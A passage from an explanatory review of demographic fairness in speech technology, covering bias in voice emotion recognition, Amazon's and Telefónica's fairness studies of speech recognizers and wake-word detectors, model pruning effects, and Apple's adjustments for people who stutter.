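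Human recordings have real accents but allow less control. The speakers in *VIBE*'s main accent comparison read the same paragraph, but they differed in age, fluency, speed and recording equipment, and these differences may not have been spread evenly across the six first languages. A synthesizer can hold such things constant but may add peculiarities of its own. Shamsaie and Modarressi recommend repeating their test with several independent synthesizers and with recordings of consenting speakers. If the same accents did worst in every version, the synthesizer would no longer plausibly explain the result.

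## Studies of emotion recognition from the voice

Researchers can check a speech recognizer's output against the words a person said. Emotion recognition has no reference that firm, so researchers rely on listeners' judgments of the emotion they hear. A classifier can therefore be unfair to a group by making more mistakes on its members' voices or by reproducing listeners' misjudgments of them.

Amazon's Halo fitness band, launched in 2020, was a prominent consumer example of emotion recognition from the voice. Its Tone feature rated how positive and energetic the wearer sounded. Amazon ended support for the band in 2023. Consumers can now encounter emotion recognition in spoken chatbots, which may respond to a speaker's tone without displaying a label. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, also list tutoring software, call-center analytics and mental health assessment as uses.

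### How an emotion classifier is built

Developers start with recordings of acted or natural speech. CREMA-D, an acted collection, contains 7,442 clips in which 91 actors speak 12 sentences in six emotions. MSP-Podcast, a natural collection, contains 324 hours of podcast speech from 3,513 people. Acting lets researchers hold the words constant, but an actor told to sound angry may exaggerate.

Several people then listen to each clip and choose an emotion. At least seven people rated each CREMA-D clip. Developers can use the most common answer as the label or keep the distribution of votes. If four of seven raters hear anger, two hear no particular emotion and one hears disgust, the most common answer is "angry", while the distribution is 57% angry, 29% neutral and 14% disgusted. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) train on the distribution. When scoring, they count an emotion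 as present if its share exceeds one divided by the number of emotions, or about 17% when there are six, so this clip would count as both angry and neutral.

The classifier can be small. Lin, Chou and colleagues ran the clips through a self-supervised speech model such as WavLM, which they left unchanged, and trained two simple layers to turn its vectors into a predicted distribution over emotions. A speech language model doesn't need this extra training, because a developer can give it a clip and ask it to choose from a list of emotions.

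The usual score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of angry clips that the classifier finds with the share of its "angry" labels that are correct. When trained on equal numbers of clips from men and women, the WavLM classifier had an average F1 of 0.68 on CREMA-D and 0.41 on MSP-Podcast. MSP-Podcast had eight emotions instead of CREMA-D's six, but natural speech is also harder to classify than acted speech.

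### Whose judgment becomes the correct answer?

Chien and Lee (2023), in *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness*, studied the labels in IEMOCAP, a widely used collection in which ten actors hold conversations in pairs. Two men and four women rated the clips, with at least three raters per clip. For 7,362 clips, the researchers compared the men's consensus and the women's consensus with the label that won the overall vote.

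| Winning label | Men's consensus matched it | Women's consensus matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 35% |
| Happiness | 92% | 81% |
| Anger | 91% | 51% |
| Sadness | 86% | 54% |
| Frustration | 29% | 76% |
| All clips | 81% | 60% |

A classifier trained on these labels would learn the men's judgments of anger more than the women's. But with only six raters, the difference may reflect the habits of two particular men.

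A later study by the same researchers supports that suspicion. In *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness*, Chien and Lee (2024) added BIIC-Podcast, a collection of Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts with 30 male and 59 female raters. The women's consensus matched the label for 70% of clips and the men's for 64%, a smaller difference in the opposite direction. Women may have matched more often simply because they had more votes. For anger, the men's consensus still matched more often (87% compared with 73%).

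Raters of the same gender also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.42 among all the Mandarin raters, 0.37 among the men and 0.41 among the women. If gender explained most of the disagreement, agreement should have been higher within each gender than across the whole group.

Chien and Lee mention that culture and age also influence how people judge emotion, but they compared raters only by gender. Raters might also misjudge speakers whose accents they rarely hear, for example by mistaking an unfamiliar intonation for irritation. If so, hiring more raters from the same background would make the labels more consistent but not more accurate.

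### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Researchers mainly use two criteria to judge whether an emotion classifier treats groups equally. Demographic parity requires it to give each label equally often to every group:

P(labeled angry | woman) = P(labeled angry | man)

Equalized odds requires the classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for women and men. The true positive rate is the share of angry clips that it labels angry, and the false positive rate is the share of calm clips that it labels angry.

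Suppose a test contains 100 clips from women, of which 20 are angry, and 100 clips from men, of which 40 are angry. Two invented classifiers give these results:

| | A, women | A, men | B, women | B, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry clips labeled angry | 18 of 20 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Calm clips labeled angry | 8 of 80 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 0 of 60 (0%) |
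| All clips labeled angry | 26% | 42% | 30% | 30% |

Of the two criteria, classifier A satisfies only equalized odds and B only demographic parity. Even a perfect classifier would fail demographic parity here, because it would label 20% of the women's clips and 40% of the men's as angry. Equalized odds is therefore the more sensible criterion if the labels are right.

But suppose 20 of the 40 men rated angry were actually calm, and the raters misjudged them because of their deep voices. Classifier A would still satisfy equalized odds, because it repeats the raters' mistake. The only hint of a problem would be that it labels men angry more often than women. Demographic parity can serve as a check on the labels, although a difference between men and women may also be real.

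With more than two emotions, researchers usually compare each emotion with all the others and then combine the gaps into one figure.

### Gender gaps follow the training data

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a large early evaluation, *Emo-bias*, training 96 classifiers on six speech datasets in English and Mandarin, using 15 self-supervised speech models and one older method of representing sound. Overall, the classifiers were slightly better at recognizing women's emotions, but this average hid much larger gaps for individual emotions. On the BIIC-Podcast dataset, F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) was about 25 points higher for men on neutral speech and about 29 points higher for women on happy speech.

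The gaps tended to follow the mix of emotions in the training data. If a collection contained relatively more happy speech from women, classifiers trained on it tended to recognize happiness better in women. The correlation between the gender difference in the data and the gender gap in F1 ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 for acted collections and from 0.22 to 0.62 for podcasts. Each correlation covers only 4 to 11 emotions, so the highest values are weaker evidence than they appear.

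The underlying speech model seemed to matter less. Lin, Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each model associated women's voices with positive emotion, and found no consistent relationship between that association and the gaps in the finished classifiers. Speech recognition may differ, since experiments on encoders suggest that much of its bias enters during the original training.

Lin, Chou and colleagues then tested the effect of training data directly by making some emotions more common among men and others more common among women, at ratios from 1:1 to 1:40. The test clips stayed the same. As the imbalance increased, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates grew from about 10 to 31 percentage points on CREMA-D and from 8 to 21 on MSP-Podcast. Average F1 barely changed, falling from 0.68 to 0.64 on CREMA-D and rising from 0.41 to 0.42 on MSP-Podcast, so a developer who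 looked only at overall performance could miss the growing bias. Even at a ratio of 1:1, a gap of 8 to 10 points remained, so imbalance in the training data was not the only cause.

Speech language models have gender gaps too. Pang and colleagues tested five of them on dialogue from the television series *Friends* in English, Japanese and German. They averaged the gaps between men and women in true positives, false positives, F1 and accuracy. When OpenAI's GPT-4o mini audio model received only the speech, its average gap was 6.0 points in English, 3.7 in German and 2.6 in Japanese. Adding the correct transcript raised its accuracy across the three languages from 45% to 52%, but widened its gap from 4.4 to 5.0 points. Two other models became more accurate and less biased with the transcript. Ultravox had the smallest gap on speech alone, at 1.9 points, but it was right only 25% of the time.

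### Fairness after a change of dataset

A company might train a classifier in one language, check that it is fair and then use it in another. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025) tested whether fairness carries over by adapting classifiers from the English MSP-Podcast collection to the Mandarin BIIC-Podcast collection. They trained separate detectors for neutral speech, happiness, anger and sadness, and measured fairness on both collections.

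One remedy, reweighting, gives some training clips more influence to balance the groups. It reduced the gap in demographic parity for anger from 0.380 to 0.159 in English and from 0.534 to 0.321 in Mandarin. The remaining gap in Mandarin was twice as large as in English, but it had still shrunk, so the paper's conclusion that the benefit did not carry over is stronger than its figures support. A second table in the paper gives different values for the same reweighted model, 0.111 in English and 0.363 in Mandarin, which make the difference between the languages larger.

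The researchers' own method removes gender information while training on speech from both languages. It lowered the Mandarin gap for anger to 0.260. Compared with the same transfer method without a fairness step, it also lowered average recall by 1.2 to 2.5 points, depending on the emotion. The size of this drop is uncertain because the paper's overall recall figures are several points higher than its figures for either men or women, and the researchers don't convincingly explain why. Training also requires gender labels for speakers of the new language, which a company may not have.

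### Race, age and accent

Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, examined several characteristics together. They trained HuBERT and WavLM to recognize emotions in CREMA-D, with accuracies of 69% and 62%. They then trained a small network to predict the size of the error on each clip from the actor's sex, age group, race and ethnicity and 100 features of the recording. The network's weight for each characteristic estimates how much that characteristic contributes to the error after accounting for the others.

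The largest weights were for sex and happiness, at 0.14 for HuBERT and 0.18 for WavLM, meaning errors on happiness were greater for men. Errors on anger, disgust, sadness and neutral speech were somewhat greater for women.

Ogunnubi and colleagues describe the influence of age as moderate and that of race as weak, but their figures don't support this ranking. The average absolute weights across both models and all six emotions are about 0.065 for sex, 0.044 for race, 0.041 for age and 0.021 for ethnicity. For anger and for neutral speech, race had the largest weight in both models. Errors about anger were greater for actors who were not white, which matters for a product that might label a customer angry. The paper gives no uncertainty ranges for these weights. It also describes dividing the clips by emotion but not by actor, so the same voices may appear in both the training and test data.

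*Multiclass Fairness Analysis of Qwen2-Audio in Speech Emotion Recognition* (D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues, 2026) tested a speech language model on five speech collections, of which only CREMA-D had information on age or ethnicity. The average gap in true positive rates on CREMA-D was 7.8 percentage points by gender, 6.5 by ethnicity and 5.0 by age. The paper also reports larger gaps in overall accuracy, including 15.6 points by age, but these are doubtful. The actors in CREMA-D all performed roughly the same mix of emotions, so a group's overall accuracy should be close to the average of its true positive rates, and the age gap in accuracy should not be three times the age gap in true positive rates.

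The evidence on race and age in these studies comes from 91 actors repeating 12 sentences. None of the studies reports results by accent, even though accent can change the intonation that emotion classifiers rely on. The studies treat gender as male or female because the collections have no other labels.

### Remedies and what they cost

Lin, Chou and colleagues compared 13 remedies on classifiers trained on data with a 1:20 gender imbalance. The remedies included reweighting and downsampling, which discards clips from the overrepresented gender. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the speaker's gender, and trains the speech model to make that prediction fail. Group-adjusted robust optimization focuses training on whichever gender has the larger error, with a correction for small groups. Low-variance regularization pulls clips with the same emotion closer together and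 needs no gender labels.

The table gives the WavLM results, where a lower gap is better.

| Remedy | F1, CREMA-D | True positive gap | Parity gap | F1, MSP-Podcast | True positive gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Reweighting | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Downsampling | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
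| Group-adjusted optimization | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Low-variance regularization | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Reweighting seems to have worked best on CREMA-D, where it narrowed both gaps without lowering F1. The paper describes reweighting's F1 as generally comparable to the untreated classifier's, but on MSP-Podcast it fell substantially, from 0.43 to 0.37. Downsampling also narrowed the gaps but clearly lowered F1, presumably because it discards training data. Group-adjusted optimization and low-variance regularization preserved F1 better but improved fairness less.

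Adversarial training brought the classifier closer to demographic parity but greatly widened the gap in true positives. Lin, Chou and colleagues suggest that removing gender information also disrupts the relationships among emotions that occur together. The size of the effect is suspicious, because they report an F1 gap of 0.66 between men and women on CREMA-D even though average F1 fell by only 0.01. Rejecting adversarial training because of this result would be premature, especially since Upadhyay and colleagues used a form of it successfully.

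In *CO-VADA*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reduce bias that needs no information about speakers' gender or race. They briefly train a classifier, then divide the clips for each emotion into those that are easy for it to classify and those that are hard. They use voice-conversion software to make each easy clip sound like the speaker of a hard clip, ideally without changing the emotion, and train a new classifier on the original and converted clips. On CREMA-D, the gap in true positive rate between men and women fell from 0.278 to 0.233, while F1 stayed at about 0.65.

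Most of this improvement came from adding converted voices. When Tsai and colleagues paired clips at random instead of matching easy with hard ones, the gap was 0.240. The method depends on the conversion preserving the emotion, because each new clip keeps the original clip's label.

Chien and Lee (2023) addressed bias from raters rather than speakers. Their method removes differences between male and female raters from the classifier's internal vectors. For neutral speech, it cut the demographic parity gap between male and female raters from 0.650 to 0.350. Chien and Lee emphasize F1 losses of 1 to 2 points on clips where male and female raters agreed, but they omit sadness, for which F1 fell from 88.5 to 80.0 on those clips. Across all clips, F1 for neutral speech fell from 77.7 to 68.8.

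Treating groups equally can also make the treatment of individuals less consistent. When Chien and Lee removed more information about the raters' gender in their 2024 study, they found a lower score for how consistently similar clips were treated. The drop was generally below 4% on IEMOCAP but reached around 20% on the Mandarin podcasts, which had many more raters.

Pang and colleagues built fairness into the training of a speech language model, Qwen2-Audio. In simplified form, they minimized:

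total loss = emotion loss + λ × (largest gender gap in any language)²

The gender gap here is the difference between the average loss for women and for men. Penalizing the largest gap among languages prevents good results in English from offsetting bad results in Japanese. The penalty's weight, λ, starts at zero and rises during training whenever the gap on a separate set of clips exceeds a fixed tolerance, so the model can learn the task before the penalty has much effect.

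On speech alone, the method reduced the average gender gap from 5.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.3, and raised F1 from 47.5 to 51.4 (out of 100). When the model also received transcripts, F1 rose from 56.1 to 57.7, but the gap also rose, from 3.4 to 3.5 points. Such small differences could be due to chance, since the paper reports results from only one random seed. A fixed λ of 10 reduced the speech-only gap to 2.5 points but lowered F1 to 29.7, below the model's score before fine-tuning, so the smaller gap mainly reflects poor performance for everyone.

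### Does the voice reveal the emotion?

A deeper objection to emotion recognition is that a voice may not show what a person feels. Someone can speak evenly while furious, or loudly because the room is noisy. The labels don't resolve this, because an actor who performs anger need not feel it, and people who rate podcast recordings never learn what the speaker felt. A classifier can therefore match its labels perfectly and still be wrong about people's emotions. Such doubts contributed to the EU's restrictions on emotion recognition.

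Equal error rates across groups don't show that a system can recognize emotion. A program that ignores the recording and labels 30% of clips angry at random will, on average, label 30% of angry women, angry men, calm women and calm men as angry. It satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but its labels carry no information about anyone's emotions. Fairness tests are therefore useful only after there is reason to believe that a system's labels do carry such information.

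Some researchers make the task more modest by treating the label as a description of how a voice sounds to listeners, and they keep disagreement among raters as useful information. Lin, Chou and colleagues train on the whole distribution of votes because a speaker can convey several emotions at once. Upadhyay, Chien and colleagues group raters who perceive emotions similarly and use these groups to create additional labels (*Learning with Rater-Expanded Label Space to Improve Speech Emotion Recognition*, 2024). Chien and Lee propose letting users switch between a prediction of how men would judge the clip, a prediction of how women would, and a gender-neutral one.

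Judging a system by whether it matches what most listeners hear is reasonable for some products. A chatbot that softens its tone when someone sounds upset to most listeners can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong about the person's feelings. The approach is poorly suited to mental health monitoring, which depends on what the person actually feels. Current tests also don't fully follow it. Lin, Chou and colleagues kept only clips on which more than half of the raters agreed, which excludes many of the ambiguous voices that a product would have to handle in ordinary conversation.

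## Studies by product makers: wake words, commands and pauses

Companies that make voice products can study the requests people make to devices at home, which outside researchers rarely hear. They can also change the software and measure the effect. But companies choose what to publish, and they often leave out absolute error rates, the recordings, or even which customers got the worse service.

### How Amazon looked for poorly served customers

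In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022), Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon's Alexa division used requests that people in the United States had made to a commercial voice assistant. The researchers had no information about individual customers' race, age or first language, so they tried two indirect ways of finding groups for whom the speech recognizer worked badly.

For the first, the researchers estimated each device's ZIP code from its location and looked up the area's demographics in census data. For each demographic category, they compared the recognizer's average confidence in ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to that category with its average confidence everywhere else. Confidence is the recognizer's own estimate of the probability that a transcript is correct. It requires no human transcripts, so the researchers could calculate it for 4.5 million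 hours of speech.

The largest difference was in a category of 431 ZIP codes, out of about 41,700, where confidence was 11.7% below the overall average. On a smaller set of transcribed requests, the word error rate (WER) was 41.7% higher there than elsewhere. People in both sets of ZIP codes asked for similar things, so the kind of request probably doesn't explain the gap. The paper doesn't name the category, so readers can't tell whether these were, for example, mostly Black or mostly Hispanic neighborhoods.

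The second method grouped customers by voice. A neural network converted each person's recordings of the wake word into a vector representing their voice, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into 50 groups of similar voices. The researchers ranked the groups by the recognizer's confidence and combined the lowest 10%. The combined group had a WER 65% higher than everyone else's. It covered 10% of the speech, compared with 0.8% for the selected ZIP codes.

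Dheram and colleagues conclude that grouping customers by voice reveals larger disparities. This result is partly built into the method, because they chose voice groups with low recognition confidence. They chose the census category the same way, but from fewer and cruder options, and the two results come from different sets of recordings. The researchers also didn't analyze who was in the worst voice groups. A voice vector can reflect the room and the microphone as well as the speaker, so some of these customers may just have been in noisy rooms. Amazon would still want to fix recognition errors for them, but those errors would not be evidence of demographic bias.

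Human transcribers also found the poorly served customers harder to understand. Three of them transcribed each request independently, and all three versions differed for 26.2% of requests from the selected ZIP codes, compared with 16.9% of those from elsewhere. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from mistakes in the reference transcripts.

### Amazon's two remedies

The researchers tested two remedies on a newer recognizer, whose WER was 56.3% higher in the selected ZIP codes than elsewhere. One was oversampling, or training on more speech from the underrepresented group. They raised the selected ZIP codes' share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%, using transcripts from a stronger recognizer. The other remedy gave the recognizer an extra yes-or-no input indicating whether a request came from one of the selected ZIP codes, so that during training it could learn to interpret the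 same sound differently for each group.

| Version of the recognizer | Relative WER gap | Change in WER, selected ZIP codes | Change in WER, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | – | – |
| Oversampling | 46.2% | 5% lower | 1.6% higher |
| Group as an input | 38.5% | 10% lower | 1.6% higher |
| Both | 40.0% | 9% lower | 1.6% higher |

Combining the remedies didn't help further, probably because a ZIP code is a poor guide to how someone speaks. When the researchers trained a classifier to recognize the group by sound, it assigned only 40% of the additional training recordings to the group they were supposed to represent. A recognizer that relies on ZIP codes would also treat a customer's unchanged voice differently after a move across town.

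The gap narrowed partly because recognition got slightly worse for everyone else. Without that decline, oversampling would have reduced the gap to 48.5% instead of 46.2%. The selected ZIP codes supply less than 1% of the speech, so by the paper's figures, average WER must have risen by about 1.5%, although the abstract describes the remedies as leaving overall accuracy intact. That increase seems worth accepting for a 10% reduction in errors among the customers with the most errors.

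The paper doesn't show how bad the service was. A relative gap of 56.3% could mean error rates of 4% and 6.3%, which few customers would notice, or 20% and 31.3%, which would make the assistant frustrating to use. The researchers also discarded the 3.9% of requests with the lowest confidence because these were typically noise, but some may have come from the people whose speech the recognizer transcribed least accurately.

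### Did the device do what the person asked?

Amazon kept its recordings private, but Sonos published commands from 1,038 people as the Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset (Sekkat and colleagues, 2024), which Herron and colleagues used to study encoders. The dataset includes information on gender, age, dialect and ethnicity. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* points out that the recordings are clean and similar in quality, so cheap microphones are an unlikely explanation for any gap between groups. But clean recordings can't show how well a smart speaker works across a noisy room. The dataset is also uninformative about old age, because its oldest group runs from 55 to 100.

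On a smart speaker, the gap between groups in word error rate (WER) can differ from the gap in how often their commands work. Suppose two groups of customers ask for songs and have the same WER, with one word in ten misrecognized. If the errors fall on "please" and "the" for one group but on song titles for the other, only the second group will hear the wrong song or nothing.

Differences in WER can also be larger than differences in how often the assistant chooses the wrong action. In the Apple study by Lea and colleagues, the average WER was ten times as high for people with a severe stutter as for people with a mild one, but the assistant chose the wrong action less than four times as often (18.4% and 4.9%). Someone who only sets timers would experience the smaller difference, and someone who dictates messages would experience the larger one.

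### Fairer wake words without demographic labels

A wake-word detector is far smaller than a recognizer and works with only a second or two of sound. In *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026) tried to make a fairer detector for the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica. Companies often don't know their customers' demographics and may not want to collect this sensitive information, so the researchers used demographic labels only to test the detector, not to train it.

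The researchers had about 5,800 recordings from 546 people. Some contained the wake phrase "OK Aura", and others contained similar phrases that should not wake the device, such as "Hola Laura". The detector processed 1.5 seconds of audio at a time. For each group, the researchers calculated an F1 score, which falls when the detector misses the wake phrase or responds to something else. They measured unfairness as the difference between the highest and lowest F1 scores among the groups.

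Four of the training methods altered randomly chosen training recordings. One, frequency masking, blanked out a band of frequencies. Men's and women's voices differ in pitch, so a detector that relied on a narrow band around the typical pitch of one group might miss voices from the other. If that band is sometimes missing during training, the detector has to use the rest of the sound as well. Another method amplified some frequencies and weakened others, a third blended the frequency patterns of two recordings, and the fourth imitated different microphones.

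A fifth method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a large one. The large model used an encoder trained on 4.5 million hours of multilingual speech. It had much smaller gaps than the original detector but was too big to run on a device. The small detector learned to reproduce both the correct answers and the large model's probabilities.

Frequency masking gave the most consistent results. According to the abstract, it reduced the gap by 40% for sex, 84% for age and 40% for accent, but the paper's scores for each group imply smaller reductions for age and accent.

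| Characteristic | F1 gap before | F1 gap after masking | Reduction implied by the scores | Reduction in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.0038 | 0.0023 | 39% | 40% |
| Age | 0.0129 | 0.0052 | 60% | 84% |
| Accent | 0.0092 | 0.0089 | 3% | 40% |

The age gap also shrank mainly because the detector got worse for the age group with the highest score. F1 for people aged 21 to 30 fell from 0.9956 to 0.9880, while F1 for people aged 41 to 50 rose only from 0.9827 to 0.9847. The score for speakers from northern Spain, which had been the lowest of any accent group, did not improve.

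All these differences are tiny. The youngest group had 115 scored recordings, so one more miss would lower its F1 by about 0.004. The original age gap amounts to about three recordings. Several other methods narrowed one gap and widened another. Amplifying and weakening frequencies, for example, cut the gap between the sexes by 88% but widened the accent gap by 40%. With so few errors, chance could explain much of this pattern.

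The test group was also small, with 47 speakers, none under 21 and only one over 50. It therefore included almost no children or older adults, whom the researchers name as likely to have trouble with wake words. López and colleagues also acknowledge that the F1 score doesn't distinguish missed wake words from false activations. Still, the study shows that a company can test for gaps with a modest set of labeled recordings even if it trains without labels.

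### Shrinking models to fit a device

Developers often shrink a model before installing it on a phone or speaker. A common method is pruning, which removes the parts of a neural network that seem to contribute least. If those parts mattered mainly for voices that were rare in the training data, pruning could lower accuracy for some groups while barely changing the average.

In *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile* (2022), Hutiri, Ding and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Nokia Bell Labs studied bias in keyword spotting, in which a device listens for a few set words. They found that developers' choices of how much of the network to prune, and what learning rate to use during pruning, could create differences in accuracy between men and women.

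Besides pruning, the choice of a lightweight network, the way the software represented sound, and the sample rate (the number of times per second the sound is measured) could also produce a gap. A lower sample rate saves computation but discards high frequencies. Engineers usually choose such settings for speed and battery life, and may not realize that these settings affect men and women differently. Hutiri and colleagues argue that engineers can address the problem with little effort by comparing settings for fairness as well as accuracy before choosing one.

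Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, where one kind of pruning reduced bias, but they measured a different kind of bias. They tested whether a model's vectors for women's voices were closer to its vectors for positive-sounding speech than its vectors for men's voices were, and ran similar comparisons between young and old speakers and between American and Korean speakers. The standard version of wav2vec 2.0 scored 1.21 for gender, on a scale where 0.2 is a small association and 0.8 a large one.

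Removing whole rows from certain layers of the network generally weakened these associations. Removing individual weights, the numbers a network learns in training, consistently weakened only the age association, and distillation tended to strengthen the gender association. The compressed models also recognized speech less accurately. wav2vec 2.0 got 5.7% of speech sounds wrong before compression and 17.3% after the heaviest row pruning. Lin, Lin and colleagues didn't report these errors by group, so a pruned model could have had weaker stereotypes and still have misrecognized women's speech more often than men's. Their results are therefore compatible with those of the keyword study, which is the only one of the two that bears directly on whether a device responds equally well to everyone.

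Results for full speech recognition are closer to the keyword result. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, researchers at the University of Essex combined Whisper's encoder with a language model and removed layers from the encoder. Removing two of the 32 layers lowered the average WER on Fair-Speech from 21.6% to 21.1%, but raised the WER for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%.

That first change may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each version only once, and the WER for Native American speakers fell by an unexplained 2.5 points at the same step. The effect of removing eight layers is less likely to be due to chance. WER rose to 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers, which widened the gap between them from 13.5 to 24.5 points. The ratio fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92, because both groups' error rates nearly doubled. On Common Voice, the gap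 between American and South Asian accents grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points, again with little change in the ratio. Pruning therefore seems to add the most errors for people who already had the most, even when it raises every group's error rate by a similar proportion.

### Waiting longer for people who stutter

In 2022, Lea and colleagues surveyed 61 people in the United States who stutter. Twenty-five said that voice assistants cut them off often or always, and 25 said that wake words worked for them sometimes at best. Many phones avoid both problems by letting the user hold down a button while speaking. All 27 respondents who had this feature found it useful. People using a smart speaker from across the room usually have no such button within reach.

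The researchers also collected recordings from 91 people who stutter, most of whom had taken the survey. Each recorded about 120 commands on a smartphone, such as asking for the lyrics of a song they liked, and most also dictated ten messages. Apple's standard endpointer cut off more than half of the recordings for seven of the 41 people in the test group. Cut-offs were most common among people with many blocks, which are moments when a speaker tries to say a word but no sound comes out. A block resembles the silence that the endpointer treats as the end of a request.

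The endpointer continuously estimates the probability that the speaker has finished, and stops listening when this estimate passes a threshold. Lea and colleagues raised only the threshold. They used recordings from 50 people to find three new thresholds, one each for mild, moderate and severe stutters, that would cut off about 3% of requests from people in that group. They then tested the thresholds on the other 41 people, all of whom had a moderate or severe stutter.

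| Threshold set for | Requests cut off | Median wait after speaking | Wait exceeded by 5% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds | 1.27 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds | 2.75 seconds |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds | 3.17 seconds |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds | 3.84 seconds |

Raising the threshold one step prevents about four in five cut-offs and adds 1.2 seconds to the typical wait. The highest threshold prevents nearly all of them, but waiting three seconds after "turn on the light" would annoy most people, including many who stutter. The researchers suggest letting users choose among a few settings. Unlike Amazon's use of ZIP codes, this doesn't require the company to guess who belongs to which group, but it helps only people who know the setting exists.

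Because the test used finished recordings, it couldn't show how people would react to a more patient assistant. The benefit might be larger than the table suggests, because fewer interruptions might lead to more fluent speech. One person in the survey said that being cut off makes them feel rushed, which makes their stutter worse. However, the participants recorded themselves alone in a quiet place, and some people stutter more in company.

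In their survey of fairness research, Lin and colleagues warn that endpointing also cuts off people who pause mid-sentence for cognitive reasons. This would include many people with dementia. Lea and colleagues expect longer thresholds to help people with aphasia and people with Parkinson's disease, whose speech can include unpredictable silences, but they tested neither group. Someone searching for a word may well pause for more than three seconds, and even Apple's highest threshold would then be too low.

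### Handling repeated sounds and words

Waiting longer doesn't help if the recognizer then transcribes the speech incorrectly. Among the 41 people in the test group, the average word error rate was 25.4%, and 81% of the errors were inserted words. Many came from repeated syllables that the recognizer transcribed as separate words. For example, if someone repeated part of "vocabulary", the transcript might read "vocab cab Cavaleri".

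Lea and colleagues made two changes without retraining the recognizer on stuttered speech. First, they adjusted the decoder to rely more on which wordings are likely and less on the sound, and to penalize additional words. This cut WER to 12.4%. Second, they used software to edit the finished transcript. It deleted a repeated word or phrase if a language model assigned the repetition a low probability, so it would keep both uses of "had" in "we had had many discussions". It also removed "oh", which the recognizer often wrote when someone said "um", unless "oh" meant zero. Editing alone cut WER to 18.1%, and both changes together cut it to 9.9%. The share of commands that led to the wrong action fell from 10.4% to 5.4%.

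For comparison, the researchers ran the recordings from all 91 people through Apple's older recognizers. WER fell from 29.5% with the fall 2017 version to 19.9% with the spring 2022 version. General progress over that period thus removed about a third of the errors, while two inexpensive adjustments removed about 60% in the group with more severe stutters. Companies can evidently improve their products for people who stutter without waiting for better models or thousands of hours of stuttered speech.

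The adjustments have drawbacks, though. A decoder that favors likely wording may do worse on unusual names, and the editing software could shorten "I am so so happy" against the speaker's wishes. The product also still works badly for some people, which the average doesn't show. After both changes, about a third of the test group had a WER of 10% or more.

*Latent Phrase Matching for Dysarthric Speech* describes a system from Apple researchers that recognizes a set of recorded phrases instead of transcribing speech in general. It is designed for people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech hard to understand. The user records a few examples of each phrase, and the system compares later speech with them, so it doesn't rely on how words are normally pronounced. In Apple's own recordings of 32 people, it improved the share of phrases recognized by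 60% over a commercial recognizer, regardless of how severe the dysarthria was. Accuracy declined as users added phrases, but the system still did better than ordinary recognizers with 50 phrases, which is enough to control lights and music but not to dictate a message.

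## Diaries, surveys and experiments with users

Accuracy tests count errors without measuring their effect on users. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) asks, for example, whether users can tell a word error rate (WER) of 5% from one of 10%, and how the effect of similar errors differs between a medical record and a casual text. Answering such questions requires studying users. Much of this work concerns Black Americans, whose error rate in the 2020 audit of five companies was nearly twice that of White speakers.

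### A two-week diary study

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to record their experiences with voice technology over two weeks. The team, which included Google researchers, screened 1,865 people on a research platform and chose native English speakers who used voice technology at least a few times a month, including in a Google product. All 30 had also said they experienced errors and thought the way they spoke was a cause.

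For five days, participants logged uses of voice technology as they happened, noting the device, the task and how satisfied they were. They also recorded one-minute videos and later re-created a bad experience on camera. One participant's phone called the wrong person, and another's message conveyed the opposite of what they meant.

When errors occurred, 23 of the 30 felt frustrated, 17 bothered, 16 disappointed, 15 angry and 10 anxious. Nine thought the technology wasn't designed for accents or slang, and six thought it didn't understand their speech patterns. Five blamed the way they had spoken. When the researchers asked which personal attributes came to mind during errors, six participants named race and six named where they were from.

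The study can't show how common these beliefs are among Black users, because every participant already connected errors with their own speech. It also had no comparison group, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that problems such as calling the wrong contact may be just as frequent and frustrating for other people.

### An experiment with scripted errors

In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) compared Black and White users. A microaggression is an everyday slight, often unintended, that conveys a negative view of someone's group. People of color often describe having to repeat themselves as a microaggression, and the researchers wanted to know whether a device's errors have a similar effect.

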